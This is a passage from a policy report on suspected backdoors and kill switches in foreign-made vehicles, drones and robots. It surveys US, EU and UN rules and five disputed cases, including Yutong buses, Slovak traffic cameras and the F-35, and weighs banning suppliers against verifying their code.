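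The rule has already affected companies that few buyers think of as Chinese. *Polestar Barred from U.S. Market Under Connected Vehicle Rule* (Brown, 2026) reports that Polestar, a Swedish brand controlled by China's Geely, has lost permission to sell new cars in the United States from model year 2027. Volvo, which Geely also controls, can still sell them there. *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that Ford has applied for permission to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus. Ford writes that car's software in the United States but installs it in China, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026).

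Congress may go further with the Connected Vehicle Security Act, which would ban the import, manufacture and sale of connected vehicles, software and hardware linked to China. Four lawmakers announced an agreement on the bill in early December 2026. The House of Representatives planned to vote the following week, and the bill needed a two-thirds majority (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). It had passed neither chamber by December 4 (Prokerala, *US lawmakers reach deal to ban Chinese-linked vehicles*, 2026). In July Ted Cruz, the chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, had warned that an earlier version needed substantial revision (Li, *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*, 2026).

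Sponsors of the proposed ban on Chinese vehicles also openly want to protect American carmakers. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), Moolenaar cites both national security and unfair competition. The economic argument may be sound, but it is not evidence that the cars contain hidden triggers.

### US restrictions on foreign-made drones and robots

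Almost any product that emits radio waves needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can sell it in the United States. The FCC keeps a Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk, and new models of listed equipment cannot get approval. On December 22, 2025, the FCC added all foreign-made drones and their critical components to the list. The assessment behind the decision cited surveillance, data theft and "destructive operations", according to Inside Global Tech (2026).

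The drone restrictions cover more components than the car rule. The law firm Steptoe lists flight controllers, navigation systems, sensors, cameras, batteries and motors, along with their software, among the critical components. The government therefore treats a foreign lidar sensor as a security risk on a drone but apparently not on a car.

Until January 1, 2028, the restrictions do not apply to drones on the Pentagon's approved "Blue UAS" list, or to drones made in the United States with domestic parts worth more than 65 percent of their total cost. This threshold does not account for a part's access to the drone's software. A foreign navigation chip might make up 1 percent of a drone's cost and still supply the drone's location to its software. Toy drones are also exempt if they have no satellite navigation, camera or network connection, among other limits. These toys would have few ways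 to detect a trigger and could do little harm.

Other manufacturers can apply for individual approval. They must submit a detailed bill of materials, the country of origin of every component, including software and firmware, and a plan to move production to the United States. Moving production does not remove a backdoor from source code, although it may bring the people who write and install the code under American law.

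People can keep flying the drones they own, and shops can still sell models the FCC approved earlier. The FCC has also allowed those models to receive software and firmware updates until at least January 1, 2029. An update can deliver malicious code, but the FCC evidently considered it riskier to leave known flaws unpatched.

In July 2026 the FCC proposed to stop imports and sales of previously approved drones and parts from nine companies, according to sUAS News' *Rupprecht Law* (2026). Popa (2026), in *The FCC wants to ban DJI drones it already approved*, describes a proposal against models from DJI, the large Chinese drone maker, that carry lidar, thermal cameras or spraying equipment. DJI called the change a "total reversal", according to TechRadar's *The FCC could start banning DJI drones that have previously been approved*. On December 1, Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone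 Ban*, still described the rules as proposed. Timm objects that search-and-rescue teams depend on thermal cameras, and that a drone counts as "military-grade" if it has any one of seven capabilities. Although a thermal camera makes a drone more useful to an enemy, it doesn't make the drone more likely to contain hidden code.

The FCC had added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List by October, according to *Covered List Roundup*, from the law firm Wiley. That month the FCC also began to refuse some products because they contained a single programmable chip from a listed company, no matter who made the rest.

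Equipment for the US government's own use does not need FCC approval, so these restrictions do not directly govern military drones. A separate law from December 2019 bars the Defense Department from buying Chinese drones or drones with certain Chinese parts.

### European and UN rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software that can exchange data with another device or a network. A drone that flies without a radio link is still covered if somebody loads its missions from a laptop. The law entered into force in December 2024. It set September 11, 2026 as the start date for the duty to report security problems and December 11, 2027 as the start date for almost all its other requirements.

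Several of its duties bear on hidden code:

- Manufacturers must check that components from other suppliers, including open-source ones, do not compromise the product's security.
- They must keep a software bill of materials that covers at least the top-level components. They have to show it to the authorities on request, but not to customers.
- The product must protect its programs and settings from changes the user has not authorized, and report any corruption.
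- It must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities.
- If a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it must warn the authorities within 24 hours.

The word "known" limits what the law can do about a backdoor. A manufacturer that made reasonable checks but never found the backdoor in its supplier's firmware may have broken no rule. If the manufacturer planted the backdoor itself, it is breaking the law, but it can't be penalized until someone finds the code. Manufacturers of most robots and drones can also assess their own products without an outside laboratory. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

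The law also requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities with updates. The maker of a sealed robot would need to give technicians some way to install them.

The Act exempts cars, certified aircraft and medical devices, which have their own rules. It also exempts products developed or modified exclusively for defence or national security, such as purpose-built military drones. An ordinary commercial drone is still covered if an army buys it.

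#### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two United Nations regulations, which took effect in January 2021, cover cars, vans, trucks and buses. The EU has required new vehicle types to comply with both regulations since July 2022, and all new vehicles since July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement under which they were adopted.

Under Regulation 155, which covers cybersecurity, an authority must certify a manufacturer's system for managing security before the manufacturer can get a vehicle approved. The certificate lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must identify risks from suppliers, test its countermeasures, monitor vehicles on the road for attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. An annex lists threats to consider, including parts "engineered to enable an attack" and software corrupted before an otherwise intact update process begins, as happened at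 SolarWinds. The annex's countermeasure for the second threat is a secure update procedure, which would still deliver the corrupted software.

Regulation 156 covers software updates. The manufacturer must protect them from tampering, record which software versions each approved system may run, and keep data for checking their integrity. An investigator could use these records to tell whether a car's software had changed after approval, but not whether the approved version already contained a hidden trigger.

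The EU's vehicle approval law does not apply to vehicles built or adapted only for armed forces. Neither UN regulation covers drones, and a purpose-built military drone also falls outside the Cyber Resilience Act. How closely anyone examines the drone's firmware therefore depends on the contract between the armed forces and the manufacturer.

### What investigators found in five disputed cases

Politicians and journalists often cite the same few cases as evidence that foreign machines contain backdoors or off switches. The findings differ a good deal from case to case.

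| Case | What the evidence shows | Hidden trigger | Would sealing block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yutong buses | An ordinary update function that reaches the power supply | None found | Yes |
| Unitree Go1 robots | A remote-access service that the documentation did not mention | None found | Yes |
| Slovak traffic cameras | A hidden access path | Yes, a text message from a listed number | Yes |
| Royal Navy drone | A dependency on Chinese technology | Not established | Unknown |
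| F-35 fighters | A dependency on US software, data and parts | None found | No, because the aircraft would still need support |

#### Yutong buses

In autumn 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and the surrounding region, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* states that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus through a Romanian SIM card for updates and diagnostics. This access included the control system for the battery and power supply, so in theory Yutong could stop the bus. The cameras had no internet connection. ScandAsia reported that Ruter found no evidence that anyone had misused the access.

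In Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, Yutong said it updates a bus only with the operator's explicit approval, and that updates affect comfort, displays and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. This conflicts with Ruter's finding on the power supply. Yutong may have meant only steering and brakes, but cutting the power would also stop a bus.

The other bus, from the Dutch company VDL, could not receive remote updates. Fortune (2025) reports that it was three years old and the Yutong was new, so the difference may reflect age as much as country of origin. Many new Western vehicles also accept remote updates.

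Ruter responded by developing firewalls and a way to delay incoming signals, so that its staff can inspect an update before it reaches the bus. These measures are sensible against remote access, but they would not affect a date trigger already in the bus. Ruter's test concentrated on surveillance and remote access and was not designed to look for one. The US connected-vehicle rule would not have excluded the bus, which is too heavy for the rule to cover.

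#### Unitree robots

Investigators found an access path in the Go1 robot dog, but Unitree disputes that it was a deliberate backdoor. In September 2025 researchers disclosed that anyone within Bluetooth range could take over several newer Unitree robots, because all of them used the same fixed encryption key. The security company Alias Robotics also reported that the newer G1 humanoid sent data about its condition to servers in China every five minutes without notifying its owner. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

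The Bluetooth flaw looks like careless design, since it let anyone in and gave Unitree no special advantage. The data transfers were undisclosed, but sending data is different from accepting commands. None of these findings involves code triggered by a date, a place or a sensor signal. They are good evidence that Unitree's security was poor, which would make it easier for someone else to plant such code.

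#### Slovak traffic cameras

The Slovak case comes closest to a triggered backdoor, although the cameras are not autonomous machines. In August 2026, *Slovakia discovers Russian backdoors in 279 new traffic cameras* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Slovakia's national security authority had found a fixed list of Russian phone numbers in newly installed speed cameras. A text message from one of those numbers could open a command line on the camera and give access to its network. Anyone who knew a camera's internet address could also watch its live picture without a password.

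These cameras have all four parts of Thomas and Francillon's definition. The input comes from the mobile network, the trigger is a match with the list, the payload opens the command line, and the sender then has control. The function's purpose is less certain. Some industrial equipment accepts text messages from approved numbers so that technicians can repair it remotely, and a Russian manufacturer would naturally list Russian numbers. But the buyer evidently did not know about the function, and an intelligence service could use it just as easily as a technician.

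The cameras are thought to be a Russian model under another name. Slovakia reportedly bought them through a shell company in Cyprus with false certificates. The Slovak government at first denied that they were Russian and rejected the security concerns. The system is now switched off. If the reports are right, a ban on Russian products would have failed unless somebody had checked where the cameras really came from. An inspection of the software revealed the phone numbers.

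#### The Royal Navy drone

In the opinion piece *Made in China, flying for Britain*, Flack (2026) treats Chinese technology in a Royal Navy drone as a warning about defence equipment. A Chinese part shows that the drone depends on a supplier its owner may not trust, but somebody would have to examine the part's firmware or circuit to show that it contains a hidden function. The case also suggests that a navy can have trouble keeping track of what is in its own aircraft.

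#### The F-35 "kill switch"

In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, some European politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could disable the F-35 fighters it had sold to its allies. A spokesman for the German defence company Hensoldt told the newspaper Bild that a kill switch was more than a rumour. He offered no technical evidence and added that the United States could more easily ground the aircraft by withholding mission data.

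The Pentagon's F-35 office said there was no kill switch. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, said it gives customers everything they need to maintain the aircraft. Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft, and the Swiss defence ministry also rejected the claim. These denials come from people with a stake in the programme, and most foreign operators cannot easily confirm the denials because they cannot inspect the full source code.

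No one disputes that foreign operators of the F-35 depend on the United States. American laboratories prepare the mission data files that the aircraft uses to recognize enemy radars for most of these operators, and spare parts and software updates come through a system under US control. Without this support, the aircraft would still fly, but it would become less effective against new threats and, after a while, harder to keep in service. The United States could therefore put pressure on an ally without a hidden trigger, and an ally that searched the code and found nothing would be just as dependent.

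### The case for exclusion and the case for verification

Supporters of exclusion do not have to prove that a supplier has done anything wrong. This is an advantage when tests can miss a rare trigger and analysts often cannot tell a backdoor from a bug. A ban also covers future updates. A manufacturer that is honest today may later receive an order from its government, after inspections have ended. The Bureau's argument about Chinese and Russian law depends on this possibility.

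Other governments also seek access to devices. Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that an EU proposal against child abuse material could push makers of care and telepresence robots to build in monitoring functions that attackers could exploit. In December 2025, EU governments revised their version to remove the explicit duty to scan messages, and lawmakers were still negotiating the text when Akalin and Giaretta wrote the paper.

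Excluding suppliers from certain countries does not protect against threats that involve trusted suppliers. A ban on Chinese parts would not have prevented the attack on Quantum Systems, a German company that supplies the German army. Nor would it have prevented the locks in Newag's trains, which affected Polish operators of Polish trains, or the SolarWinds case, which involved an American company.

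Excluding suppliers can also disrupt deliveries even when nobody suspects a hidden function. In 2022 the Pentagon stopped accepting new F-35s for about a month because a magnet in an engine pump contained a Chinese alloy. Officials said the magnet could not transmit information or harm the aircraft, and granted a waiver. Bans also reduce the number of suppliers, so a carmaker that wants lidars from two unrelated companies has fewer to choose from if Hesai is excluded.

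Verification applies the same test to every supplier, so it can catch a trigger planted by a corrupt insider in Ohio as well as one ordered by Beijing. But compliance can be expensive. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because redesigning the old model to meet the cybersecurity rules was not worthwhile. The greater difficulty is that inspectors need access to the code and have to understand what they find.

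Britain tried large-scale verification with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. From 2010, a centre that Huawei paid for and British officials oversaw examined the source code of its network equipment. By 2019 the centre had found serious defects, which British officials attributed to poor engineering rather than to the Chinese state. But the centre could offer only limited assurance. For most products, it could not confirm that the source code it had read was the code running in British networks, because the builds were not reproducible. In 2020 the government ordered phone companies to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Its main stated reason was new US sanctions, which would force Huawei to replace its chips with others that Britain might be unable to assess.

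Huawei's equipment received frequent updates, so the inspectors had to start again with each version. A sealed machine runs the same version while it stays sealed, so a buyer who can rebuild its firmware from source has to examine it only once. This makes verification more practical and removes some of the advantage of excluding the supplier, since no later update can add malicious code. But the buyer cannot correct a mistake remotely after deployment, and a supplier that knows it has only one opportunity to insert malicious code will hide it as well as it can. The buyer also cannot make this check if the supplier refuses access to the source code. Refusing to buy such parts, wherever they come from, would exclude suppliers for withholding evidence instead of for their nationality.
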